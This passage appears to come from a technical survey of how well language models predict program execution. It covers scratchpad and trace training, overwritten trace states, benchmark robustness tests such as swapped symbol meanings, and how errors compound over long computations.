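The paired design keeps the program's text the same, but the branches taken, the numbers and the length of the answer can still change with the input. Chen and colleagues did not measure how often the two runs of a program took the same branches. The questions about variables differ further from the others because they add lines to the program and require a particular answer format.

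The researchers tried to separate some of these factors with a statistical analysis of 8,721 answers about 313 Python programs, excluding NetworkX. The analysis adjusted for the model and its reasoning setting, the type of question and the collection the program came from. Each doubling of the trace length multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.05 (95% interval 0.99 to 1.11). Each doubling of the peak amount of data the program held multiplied the odds by about 1.02 (0.96 to 1.09). Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect.

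These intervals still do not rule out a substantial effect. For a run 1,000 times longer, or about ten doublings, the interval for trace length allows anything from slightly lower odds of a wrong answer to nearly three times the odds.

The analysis is also consistent with the loss of 15.9 points. It adjusts for the type of question, which largely removes the difference between short and long runs of the same program. It therefore mostly compares different programs on the same type of question, and a program that runs for a long time can be simpler than one that finishes quickly.

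Chen and colleagues then added a third measure, the amount of data held at each step, summed over the run. This raised the estimate for trace length to 1.21 per doubling, and its interval no longer included 1. But the three measures are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. The number of possible branches in a program's text didn't consistently predict errors either.

Spiess and colleagues found a similar overall trend on CRUXEval's functions. They counted the decisions made during each run, such as whether to go around a loop again. Across 14 models, average accuracy was 59% on runs with at most one decision and 34% on runs with 28 to 613. The two groups contain different programs, so the extra decisions may not be the only cause of the drop. Gemini 3 Pro, however, was no less accurate on runs with more decisions.

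A model may sometimes fail on a long run because it misses a shortcut. Chen and colleagues tested this in a small side experiment with 12 difficult long runs. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol a verified fact about each program, such as a rule linking each value to the one before, but not the answer. The model got 26 of 36 attempts right with the fact and 24 of 36 without it. When it also had to write an explanation before its answer, it got 24 right either way. In some explanations, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic error or miscopied a value. The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but knowing a useful rule was not enough to make the model reliable.

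### Simulation or familiarity?

A model can predict a program's output by working through each step, recognizing the program, or guessing from similar code. One way to test whether it works through the steps is to change the question in ways that should hardly matter if it does.

Spiess and colleagues made ten new inputs for each CRUXEval function by slightly altering the original input. In a separate test, they kept the original input and replaced the names in the program with common but irrelevant ones.

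| Model | Original questions | New inputs | New names | Functions with all ten new inputs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% | 96.6% | 93.9% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.1% | 79.6% | 75.8% | 56.1% |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy hardly changed on the new inputs, so its high score can't come from remembering the original answers. GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points, although it was newer and larger than GPT-5 Nano. Its accuracy on the original inputs also fell, to 76.2%, when the researchers told it to pay attention to data types and possible errors. That was almost the same as its 76.0% on the new inputs. Its near-perfect score therefore depended on both the original questions and the original instructions, as we would expect if it had seen the benchmark during training.

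There are other possible explanations. Spiess and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed version of a larger model, and that compression made it less prone to overfitting (learning the details of particular examples too closely). They also used each model's default settings, so the models may have reasoned for different amounts of time.

Wording mattered even more for inputs that make a program crash. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15% of these cases with the original instructions, which didn't mention errors, and in 81% with instructions that did. A model can therefore make a wrong prediction because it misunderstood the question, even if it could have worked out the result.

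*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which familiarity can mislead a model. In its benchmark, PLSemanticsBench, the model receives a program in a small programming language similar to C, along with a full set of formal rules for running it, and has to give the final value of every variable.

The researchers changed the rules in two ways. In one version, familiar symbols swap meanings, so "+" means subtraction, "-" means addition, and "<" means "greater than". A variable set to 7 + 2 should then have the value 5. In the other version, symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols and keywords, and the model can learn what they mean only from the rules. Even after these changes, most models could match the rules to plain-English descriptions almost perfectly, so they could generally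 read the notation.

The benchmark has 162 short programs adapted by hand from existing solutions, 165 longer ones that a language model translated from C++, and 165 randomly generated ones. The table shows results for some of the stronger models under the more detailed of two sets of rules.

| Programs | Model | Usual symbols | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted by hand | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
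| Adapted by hand | GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| Adapted by hand | QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| Adapted by hand | DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |
| Randomly generated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 39% |
| Randomly generated | GPT-5-mini | 55% | 23% | 17% |
| Randomly generated | QwQ 32B | 15% | 1% | 0% |

For most models, a familiar symbol with a different meaning was much harder than an unfamiliar symbol. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B could usually follow the rules when the symbols were new, but almost never when "+" meant subtraction. This is good evidence that such models fall back on a symbol's usual meaning even when they are given a different one.

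Written reasoning didn't help when the symbols' meanings were swapped. On the hand-adapted programs, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 25% to 77% with the usual meanings, but accuracy went from 5% to 2% with the swapped ones.

Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. It could hardly have got 98% of the programs with swapped meanings right by relying on the usual meanings, so it must have been applying the rules it was given. But it did so reliably only on simpler programs. On randomly generated programs, its accuracy fell by 30 points when the meanings were swapped.

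Trace length alone is a poor guide to how hard a program's result is to predict. The randomly generated programs were much harder than the translated ones, although their median trace lengths were similar, at 190 and 180 steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% on the translated programs with the usual symbols and 87% when the symbols' meanings were swapped. The generated programs were much longer, with a median of 794 lines against 106, and had far more deeply nested loops and branches.

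Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a simpler task on nearly all the same programs, which was to say whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. They made five faulty copies of each program, each with a different kind of error, such as division by zero, and tested only open models. On the hand-adapted programs, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 98 to 99% with the usual symbols and 71 to 77% with swapped meanings, depending on the set of rules.

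In this test, new symbols lowered scores more than swapped meanings did. On the hand-adapted programs, the median loss across the models was 32 points for new symbols and 19 for swapped meanings. The choice of errors probably explains much of this reversal. Of the five errors, only division by zero involves a symbol with a swapped meaning, and it occurs in a sixth of the test programs. A model that ignored the swap would therefore lose only about 17 points. New symbols also hide the words "break" and "continue", which a model needs to recognize for two of the other errors.

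Models can also predict a program's final result correctly without getting every step right. In PLSemanticsBench, models also had to write out the complete trace, with the rule used and the values of the variables at every step. Only four of the eleven models ever got a whole trace right. With the usual symbols and the more detailed rules, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the final values of 99% of the hand-adapted programs but the complete traces of only 32%. Some of this gap may arise because models name the wrong rule rather than lose track of the program. Marinov and colleagues found that some models identified an error correctly but gave the number of a neighbouring rule.

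Long printed records are difficult to predict even without formal rules. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes a test in which models predict everything a program prints as it runs, up to 300 lines. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the whole record right in 5.6% of cases. The researchers chose the 75 programs in each of 14 programming languages on which other models scored lowest, so the figure would be higher for typical programs.

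## Does writing out every step of the execution solve the problem?

Writing out every step helps a lot on short programs but only partly solves the problem for long ones. Models trained to do it can follow some runs for thousands of steps without a mistake, but fail on others of about a hundred steps. A full trace is also as long as the computation, so writing one saves much less work than predicting the outcome directly.

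### How trace prediction works

In trace prediction, a model receives a program and an input and writes the execution trace itself: the first line that a computer would execute, the values of the variables after it, then the next line, and so on. Here is a program with four lines:

```
n = 3
while n > 0:
    n = n - 2
print(n)
```

The loop runs twice, so the trace has seven steps:

| Step | Line executed | Value of n afterwards |
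|---|---|---|
| 1 | n = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | while n > 0 | 3 |
| 3 | n = n - 2 | 1 |
| 4 | while n > 0 | 1 |
| 5 | n = n - 2 | -1 |
| 6 | while n > 0 | -1 |
| 7 | print(n) | -1 |

At each step the model has to find the right line and work out the new values, and it can get either wrong. After step 6, for example, it has to leave the loop. No step is harder than a subtraction or a comparison, and the model gets a new forward pass for every token it writes.

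In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced this method for transformers and called the written steps a scratchpad. They first tried it on addition, where the model writes down each column's digit and carry. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine- and ten-digit numbers. Models with a scratchpad got some of these sums right, and larger models did better.

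They then trained a model with 137 billion weights to write traces of Python programs. On small computer-generated programs, it solved 20% by direct prediction and 41.5% with a scratchpad. On MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises, the two methods were almost equal (22% and 25% of test cases) when the model trained on only 374 exercises. Adding many more traces raised the scratchpad figure to 46%. The model could write at most 512 tokens, and they scored only the 212 of 500 test exercises whose traces fit within that limit, so the results leave out the longest runs.

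In a side experiment relevant to distillation, Nye and colleagues took models that had learned addition with a scratchpad and trained them to give the sum directly. The earlier practice with written steps did not help the models significantly.

### Training on millions of traces

In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025) applied the method on a far larger scale to train Code World Model (CWM), a language model with 32 billion weights. Its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions, about 70,000 traces of solutions to programming contests, and traces of the automated tests in over 21,000 software projects. To save space, the traces give a variable's value only when it changes. The team left out contest runs with more than 10,000 executed lines.

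To measure the effect of the traces, the team trained smaller models, with 8 billion weights, on different mixtures of data. Adding traces raised the models' accuracy at predicting the output of short functions in CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. It didn't help them repair real faults in larger programs, as measured by SWE-bench Verified, where their score went from 18.6% to 18.4%.

The full-size model can answer CRUXEval's questions in several ways:

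| Method | Correct outputs | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Jump to the return value, in the trace format | 58.1% | – |
| Direct answer in ordinary text | 66.6% | – |
| Full trace | 87.7% | 497 tokens |
| Free written reasoning | 94.3% | 1,164 tokens |

Free reasoning was the most accurate, but it used more than twice as many tokens as a trace. Its lead came from the last stage of training, in which the model practised reasoning on problems with checkable answers. Before that stage, full traces were more accurate, at 87.3% compared with 83.3% for free reasoning. Free reasoning also lets the model go back and check its work, which a trace doesn't allow because it records each state only once.

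### Overwriting the trace instead of extending it

Armengol-Estapé, Carbonneaux and colleagues (2025), in *What I Cannot Execute, I Do Not Understand*, compared several ways of writing a trace. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on more than 1.5 million runs of about 300,000 Python functions, a method they call Execution Tuning.

On CRUXEval, a model trained to give outputs directly got 49.3% right, and the best model trained on traces got 79.7%. On just under 100 MBPP functions with nested loops, the figures were 47.3% and 80.6%. These runs were longer, at roughly 74 lines against 12 for CRUXEval, and the format of the trace mattered more. Traces that repeated every variable at every step led to 64.5% correct outputs, while traces that listed only the changes led to 77.4%.

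Both of these formats keep the whole history. In a third format, which the researchers call a dynamic scratchpad, the model sees only the program and the current state. It writes the next state, which replaces the old one. To compare the formats on long runs, they used three simple functions:

- The Collatz function starts from a number, halves it if it is even, and triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. It counts the rounds until it reaches 1.
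- The binary counter repeatedly adds 1 to a four-digit binary number.
- The Fibonacci function builds a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it.

The table shows how many inputs each model got right.

| Format | Collatz | Binary counter | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full history, all variables | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full history, changes only | 5 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
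| Overwritten state | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 5 of 5 |

On the longest run of the binary counter, the model that overwrote its state predicted 14,055 steps in a row correctly.

Overwriting helps because an accumulated trace grows with every step. After 14,000 steps it would probably contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and these models could handle only 8,192. Even when the trace fits, the model has to find each variable's latest value among a growing number of old ones. An overwritten state looks much the same at every step, so a model that has learned single steps never has to read a text much longer than its training examples.

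The state then has to contain everything that affects the rest of the run. Suppose a loop goes through the letters "a", "b", "a", and the current letter is "a". The loop could be in its first round or its last, and a model without the history can't distinguish the two. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues therefore added a counter to the state for each loop.

On short runs, overwriting was slightly less accurate than the formats that keep the history. It produced 73.3% correct outputs on CRUXEval, about five or six percentage points fewer. Most of the gap comes from programs that process text one character at a time. Without the history, a model can't look up which character it used last, so it has to count from the beginning each time.

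The model's success on the run of 14,055 steps is impressive, but it doesn't show that the model is reliable at that length. Repeating the same few updates in a short program is probably the easiest kind of long run, and a four-digit binary counter has only 16 possible settings. Each function was also tested on at most nine inputs, and the model failed on a smaller number, 2,620, for which the counter stops sooner.

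### Losing the place in the program

In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) tested CWM on programs that are difficult only because they are long. Each program has five variables and no loops or branches, and every line reorders the variables' values. Tracking these reorderings is hard for a transformer in theory, but here CWM writes down all the values after every line, so it only has to carry out one reordering at a time.

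The programs had 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 reorderings. CWM's accuracy fell as the programs got longer and collapsed beyond 64 reorderings. Rahmani tested GPT-5 on the same traces, and it also got worse with length.

The errors mostly began when CWM wrote the wrong line. Rahmani illustrates this with a program that has three variables:

| Line in the program | Line CWM wrote | Values CWM wrote for a, b, c |
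|---|---|---|
| a, b, c = b, c, a | a, b, c = b, c, a | 6, 8, 6 |
| a, b, c = b, a, c | a, b, c = c, a, b | 6, 6, 8 |

The variables start at 6, 6 and 8. CWM gets the first reordering right. In the second, it writes a line that isn't the next one in the program, then executes that line correctly. The values should be 8, 6 and 6, and the rest of the trace builds on the wrong ones.

To test value tracking on its own, Rahmani supplied the correct line at every step and had CWM write only the values. CWM was then 90% accurate at 128 steps. CWM can therefore keep track of five changing values over a long run, and its main weakness in this test is keeping its place in the program.

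On ordinary short functions, finding the next line is easier than writing the right values. The overwriting model of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues chose the right next line in 99.5% of single steps on CRUXEval and wrote the right values in 97.7%. Finding the next line is probably harder in Rahmani's programs because they consist of up to 128 nearly identical lines, and the values of the variables give no hint about which comes next. Ordinary functions have fewer lines, and those lines look different from each other. A separate tool could supply the next line, as in Rahmani's work, but in a program with branches that tool would have to execute part of the program itself.

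Rahmani also found that some traces were too long to finish. CWM reached its limit of about 8,000 tokens on 0.8% of CRUXEval's questions. On HumanEval, another collection of short programming problems, it reached the limit on 4.1%, which was nearly half of its failures there. Typical causes were long loops and functions that process text character by character. The unfinished traces may have been correct up to the point where they were cut off.

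Most of CWM's other failures on CRUXEval involved text values. Rahmani rewrote the programs that CWM had got wrong, splitting complicated lines into simpler ones so that the trace would show more intermediate values. This raised accuracy from 85.0% to 90.4%. But splitting lines also makes traces longer, and traces of programs that handle text can then exceed the limit.

### What small models carry over to new programs

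CWM learned from ordinary text and code as well as traces, so its results don't show how much a model can learn from traces alone. Sun (2025), in *An empirical study on the limitation of Transformers in program trace generation*, trained small transformers (about 154 million weights) only on traces of computer-generated programs. Each step was trivial. The programs could add or subtract 1, test whether two values were equal, and add or remove list items, and they had no nested loops.

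The training programs had 5 to 40 lines, traces of 5 to 103 steps, up to 10 variables and lists of 5 to 10 numbers. Sun then changed one of these properties at a time and counted a trace as correct only if every step was right. The study compared ten model designs, which differ mainly in how they account for token order and choose which earlier tokens to use. The table shows the lowest and highest scores and the scores of one design, NaPE.

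| Test programs | Lowest | NaPE | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the longer training programs | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| 10 to 50 variables | 51% | 98% | 98% |
| Lists of 10 to 15 numbers | 30% | 93% | 93% |
| Traces of 121 to 142 steps | 50% | 98% | 98% |
| Traces of 172 to 300 steps | 0.5% | 94% | 94% |
| Programs of 41 to 60 lines | 22% | 57% | 65% |

On the longest traces, every design except NaPE scored below 40%. The test traces were no longer than text the models had seen in training, so the models didn't fail merely because the text was too long.

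In NaPE, half of the attention units favour recent tokens, and the other half have no built-in preference for any position. This may suit traces because the model needs both the latest values, which are usually nearby, and the program's text, which gets further away with every step. But NaPE was right on only 57% of the longer programs, and no design exceeded 65%. With the right design, models therefore handled extra steps of a familiar kind of program better than they handled longer programs.

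Each step of the trace starts with a line number, and the models at first got none of the longer programs right because they had never seen line numbers above 40. Sun solved this by starting the numbering at a random point in half of the training examples.

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with an even smaller model. It has 59.5 million weights and executes programs in MicroPy, a simple language that the researchers designed for the purpose. Like Sun's models, it trained only on traces of randomly generated programs. None of these traces was longer than 128 lines. The researchers tested it on programs written by people, including binary multiplication and a search for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and it got every token right on traces of up to 7,552 lines.

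A mechanism called PENCIL keeps the text short. When the model finishes part of a computation, such as a call to a procedure, PENCIL deletes the intermediate steps and keeps only the result. The length of the text then depends on how much the program has to store at one time, not on how many steps it has taken. For example, a program that adds up a million numbers takes at least a million steps but only has to store the current total and its position in the list.

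The training examples also suited the task. MicroPy needs only a small, fixed set of moves, such as looking up a variable or choosing one branch of a condition. Each training example was a single move, and the researchers deliberately generated examples of rare situations. A model that makes every kind of move correctly can run any MicroPy program, as long as the text fits in its 4,096-token context window.

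The two experiments differ in language, training examples and model design, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from deleting finished work. MicroPy is also far simpler than Python, with no built-in arithmetic, so programs have to add numbers bit by bit. But the result shows that a small transformer can execute unfamiliar programs over thousands of steps when each step is simple and the text stays short.

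### Skipping parts of a run

A model could save tokens by skipping some steps. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues trained a version of their model to predict the state up to ten lines ahead. At each point, it made the jump it was most confident in. On CRUXEval, this reduced the average number of steps from 8.3 to 2.9, but accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.8%.

On the Collatz function, the skipping model got the same eight inputs out of nine right with 39% of the steps. On the binary counter, it got only one right, mainly because its confidence was a poor guide to which jumps were correct. When the researchers instead used the true states to find the shortest chain of correct jumps, they found one for each of the nine inputs, with about a sixth of the usual number of steps.

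*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) describes neural debuggers, which are language models that let the user choose the jumps. An ordinary debugger is a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its variables. Neural debuggers accept similar commands, such as moving forward one line, jumping to the end of the current function, or jumping to a chosen line. The researchers made one by training CWM further, and trained a smaller one, with 1.8 billion weights, from scratch.

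Jumping from the start of a function to its return value is a form of direct prediction. On CRUXEval, the large neural debugger got 77.9% of these jumps right, or 83.2% when the command specified the line containing the return statement. Before this extra training, CWM got 58.1% in its own trace format and 87.7% when it wrote the full trace. Training on jumps therefore recovered most of the accuracy gained by writing a full trace. Part of the improvement may come from learning the format, since CWM got 66.6% when it answered directly in ordinary text.

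This is encouraging for distillation, but CRUXEval's functions are short. The small model scored only 48.0%, or 57.7% when the line was named. Beck and colleagues also gave both models the true states for the first part of a run and asked them to jump over the rest. Accuracy fell as the skipped share of the run grew, more steeply for the small model. The models usually predicted correctly which line the program would reach, and most of their errors were in variable values and function results.

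### The cost of a full trace

CWM's traces of CRUXEval functions use about 23 tokens per step. The program from the first section that prints 251502 runs its loop 1,002 times. If each round takes four lines, the trace needs more than 90,000 tokens at that rate. CWM can handle at most 131,000, so a run twice as long wouldn't fit.

The amount of computation is a bigger problem. A model with 32 billion weights performs roughly 64 billion additions and multiplications for every token, or about 1.5 trillion for one step of the trace. An ordinary processor can execute a simple line of Python in a fraction of a microsecond. Overwriting the state or deleting finished work keeps the text short, but the model still has to write every step.

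Having a model trace the steps can still be useful when running the program is impractical, for example because parts of it are missing, or when the program may be wrong. *DuET* (2026) describes a system that works out the correct result for a software test. It can run model-written code, which may contain mistakes, or have a language model work through a rough outline of the procedure. For up to about 100 steps, the model was often more accurate than the code. On longer runs the model made errors more often, and running the code was more reliable.

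Another way to shorten a trace is to summarize its routine parts. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite traces as explanations in plain English. For example, one sentence saying that a piece of text is now reversed can replace all the steps of the long loop that reversed it. They discarded explanations that ended with the wrong output. Training on the rest raised a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on CRUXEval from 48.5% to 75.5%, and a 3-billion-weight model's from 37.5% to 68.0%.

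Maimon and colleagues also trained models to predict the output of contest programs, rewarding each correct answer. The larger model then got 79.7% right on one collection, compared with 75.7% for a version that had not seen the explanations. When a model used such predictions to choose among several of its own solutions to a problem, the share of correct solutions rose by up to 5.5 points. Running the solutions instead was only slightly better.

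Reasoning about a program can show that it never stops, which a trace can't show because the trace would never end either. The *CWM* paper tests this on 230 small programs, half of which run forever on some input. CWM answered correctly for 94% of them when it reasoned in writing. When it answered directly, it was correct for 37%, which is worse than always answering that the program stops.

Summaries save tokens only where the model can predict the result of a stretch of the run without working through it. Otherwise, it has to write out the steps. That may still be worthwhile when the target process is a person's week of research, since a model can write much faster than a person works. But in IDA, a full trace corresponds to the whole tree of subquestions, and distillation is meant to avoid working through that tree.

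## How do errors grow with the length of the computation?

A model that is almost always right about a single step can still fail on most long runs, because one mistake is often enough to spoil the answer. If every step has the same small chance of error, the chance of a fully correct run falls exponentially with length. Measured accuracy often departs from this pattern. It falls more slowly when averaged over many models and programs, and can fall much faster for one model on one task. Voting among separate attempts at each step has kept a run correct for more than a million steps, but it only works if the attempts make different mistakes.

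### The simplest model

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, whatever happened before, and never repairs a mistake. The chance that all *n* steps are correct is then *p*ⁿ. If *p* is 99%, a run of 10 steps is fully correct 90% of the time, a run of 100 steps 37% of the time, and a run of 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

The step horizon at success level *s* is the number of steps at which *p*ⁿ falls to *s*. Taking logarithms of *p*ⁿ = *s* gives *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. The table shows this horizon for three levels of accuracy.

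| Per-step accuracy | Horizon at 50% | Horizon at 90% | Horizon at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 1,054 steps | 100 steps |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests of single steps therefore hide a lot of progress. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy looks tiny on such a test, but it lengthens the horizon from 69 steps to 693.

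The required level of success matters almost as much. In this model, the 90% horizon is always about 15% of the 50% horizon. A learned model with a 50% horizon of 693 steps would be a poor source of training answers for runs of that length, because half of the answers would come from runs that contain a mistake.

The formula describes runs with no errors, but a predictor only needs the right final answer. A wrong value does no harm if the program never uses it again. The formula also assumes a constant error rate and no repairs, and both assumptions are doubtful, so it is best used as a baseline for comparison with real results.

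### Why average accuracy falls more slowly

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, gave 15 open models arithmetic procedures to carry out. Each procedure starts with two numbers, and every step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two values, usually including recent results. For example, with *x* = 6 and *y* = 3, one five-step procedure goes:

1. *x* + *y* = 9
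2. 9 − *y* = 6
3. 6 / *y* = 2
4. 2 × 9 = 18
5. 18 − 6 = 12

The models could reason in writing. Their average accuracy was 63% on procedures of 5 steps and 20% on procedures of 95.

Under the simplest model, 63% at 5 steps implies a per-step accuracy of about 91%. At 95 steps, the same accuracy would give a correct run about once in 6,500 attempts. The measured 20% is more than a thousand times higher.

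A mixture of easy and hard cases can produce this pattern. Suppose the per-step accuracy is 99% in half the cases and 79% in the other half. The table compares this invented mixture with a single rate of 91.2%, which gives the same accuracy at 5 steps.

| Steps | Every case at 91.2% | Half at 99%, half at 79% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 63% |
| 25 | 10% | 39% |
| 45 | 2% | 32% |
| 95 | 0.02% | 19% |

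The hard cases cause most of the early failures. By 25 steps almost none of them succeed, and after that the average accuracy falls only as fast as accuracy on the easy cases. The average therefore doesn't follow *p*ⁿ, even though each half does exactly. For this reason, average accuracy on short runs across many kinds of cases poorly predicts accuracy on long runs.

Panda and colleagues tested models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion weights on a mix of tasks. Six models lost more than 55 percentage points of accuracy between the shortest and longest procedures, while two did so badly on short procedures that their accuracy could not fall much further. Averaged over the models, accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division.

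A single model can show the same effect. Sun, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *L0-Reasoning Bench*, had 20 models write execution traces for computer-generated Python functions. The functions contained loops and branches, but each line did something very simple, such as adding two numbers or removing an item from a list. A trace counted as correct only if every step was right. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with the values that *p*ⁿ would predict from the shortest traces:

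| Average number of steps | Measured | Predicted by *p*ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 58% | 58% |
| 80 | 40% | 4% |
| 164 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 246 | 35% | Under 0.01% |

Tripling the length from 80 to 246 steps lowered accuracy by only about 6 points, probably because the model could follow some programs reliably and others hardly at all. Longer runs often just repeat the same lines, and a model that handles them correctly in the first few rounds of a loop will probably do so in later ones. The prompt also contained four worked traces of the same function on other inputs, which may have helped more on long runs because those traces were longer too.

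The stronger model, QwQ-32B, scored over 95% on the shortest traces and 82% on the longest. An error rate per step that gives 82% at 246 steps gives 99% at 13, so these scores are compatible with a constant error rate.

On long runs, models also fail by skipping steps or giving no readable answer. In the tests by Panda and colleagues, the share of responses with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points as the procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, which could account for more than half of the total loss of accuracy. Models also wrote out too few steps more often as the procedures got longer. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o completed 112 of 126 steps on average before its first error, but often skipped steps near the end.

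Steps can also get harder as the computation goes on. In the arithmetic procedures, repeated multiplication produced numbers spanning more than 190 orders of magnitude, so a late step could be far harder than an early one. Steps that used older results were also harder, with accuracy about 24 points lower when a step could use any of the last seven results than when it depended on the one immediately before.

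### When accuracy falls faster than the simple model predicts

Rahmani tested CWM, a Meta model trained on execution traces, on programs that apply several operations to a piece of text in turn, such as reversing it, adding a prefix or removing some characters. The programs have no loops or branches between operations. CWM was right 95.3% of the time on single operations, so if errors were independent, it should be right about 79% of the time on chains of five. It was right on only 25% of them.

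| Operations in the chain | Predicted by *p*ⁿ | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 75% |
| 3 | 87% | 58% |
| 4 | 82% | 39% |
| 5 | 79% | 25% |

The later operations failed more often than the earlier ones. Going from one operation to two cut the success rate by about a fifth, and going from four to five cut it by more than a third. The 95.3% average accuracy on single operations is probably a slight overestimate, because Rahmani tested 25 operations ten times each and kept only the 15 with at least nine correct results. But that average would have to be about 76% for *p*ⁿ to give 25% at five operations.

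CWM made no errors on 70 chains of five operations on other kinds of data, with ten examples each for true-or-false values, binary digits, arithmetic, single characters, lists, sets and dictionaries. So the number of operations alone can't explain the failures on text.

Rahmani's explanation is tokenization, the way a language model divides text into tokens. The same characters can form different tokens depending on the characters around them. On its own, "-." is a single token, but the tokens in "a-.-.b" are "a", "-", ".-", "." and "b", so the token for "-." never appears. When CWM had to split this text at the last "-.", it gave the wrong result.

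An operation that adds or moves a few characters can change the tokens around them. The next operation then works on an unusual arrangement of tokens, which may make it harder than the same operation on ordinary text. Each step's difficulty would depend on the steps before it, contrary to the assumption behind *p*ⁿ. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not compare CWM with a similar model that reads single characters. Splitting complicated lines into simpler ones raised accuracy on chains of five from 25% to 28%, a smaller gain than on CRUXEval.

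This also happens outside text operations. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time on tasks that repeat one rule. The simplest task was replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, and the others were adding long numbers and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum physics. A constant error rate fitted the results poorly in all 19 combinations of model and task that they analysed. Accuracy stayed high for short strings and then dropped steeply at lengths between 7 and 344, depending on the model and task.

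One formula that Hou and colleagues fitted gives the chance of a fully correct answer as exp(−*b* × *n* × *a*ⁿ⁻¹), where *n* is the number of steps, *b* is the initial error rate and *a* describes how quickly the rate grows with length. If *a* is 1, accuracy falls exponentially. With *b* = 0.001 and *a* = 1.03, accuracy is 81% at 50 steps, 15% at 100 and almost zero at 150. With the same *b* and *a* = 1, it would be 95%, 90% and 86%. Other formulas with a steep drop fitted about as well, and Hou and colleagues don't know what causes the drop. They also put ten problems in each prompt, so longer problems made the whole reply much longer.

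These steep curves are compatible with the slow average declines because each curve describes one model on one uniform task, with no easier cases to keep the average up.

### How one mistake leads to others

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models can carry out a long plan that is given to them. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model therefore had all the information and instructions it needed.

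All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, answered without written reasoning, its chance of a fully correct run fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns.

Accuracy on single turns fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so errors carried over from earlier totals do not alone explain the decline. The growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline.

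To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy on turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower than on the first turn, which shows the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as they added more errors to the history. They call this further drop self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make new mistakes when its earlier mistakes are in its context. This is plausibly because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

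Larger models lost less accuracy as the number of turns grew. Those with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they were still less accurate when it contained errors. Written reasoning removed this effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason, which were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were right or all wrong. They reasoned about the new turn without referring back to those answers.

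Removing old turns from the text also reduced the effect. The old turns can be removed here because the latest total contains everything the model needs, as in the traces that overwrite the old state. Asking models to check their earlier answers worked less well, since the checks used up space and sometimes contained mistakes.

Written reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. The researchers measured the largest number of additions a model could do with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, with 670 billion and about a trillion weights, managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simplest error model, GPT-5's result would require a per-step accuracy of about 99.99%. These models are from 2025, and current ones may manage more.

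The low figure is the one that matters for distillation. Addition is also a fairly easy test of direct prediction, since a network could in principle add many numbers in parallel. When the researchers tested multiplication of two-by-two matrices instead, models without written reasoning couldn't reliably multiply even two of them.

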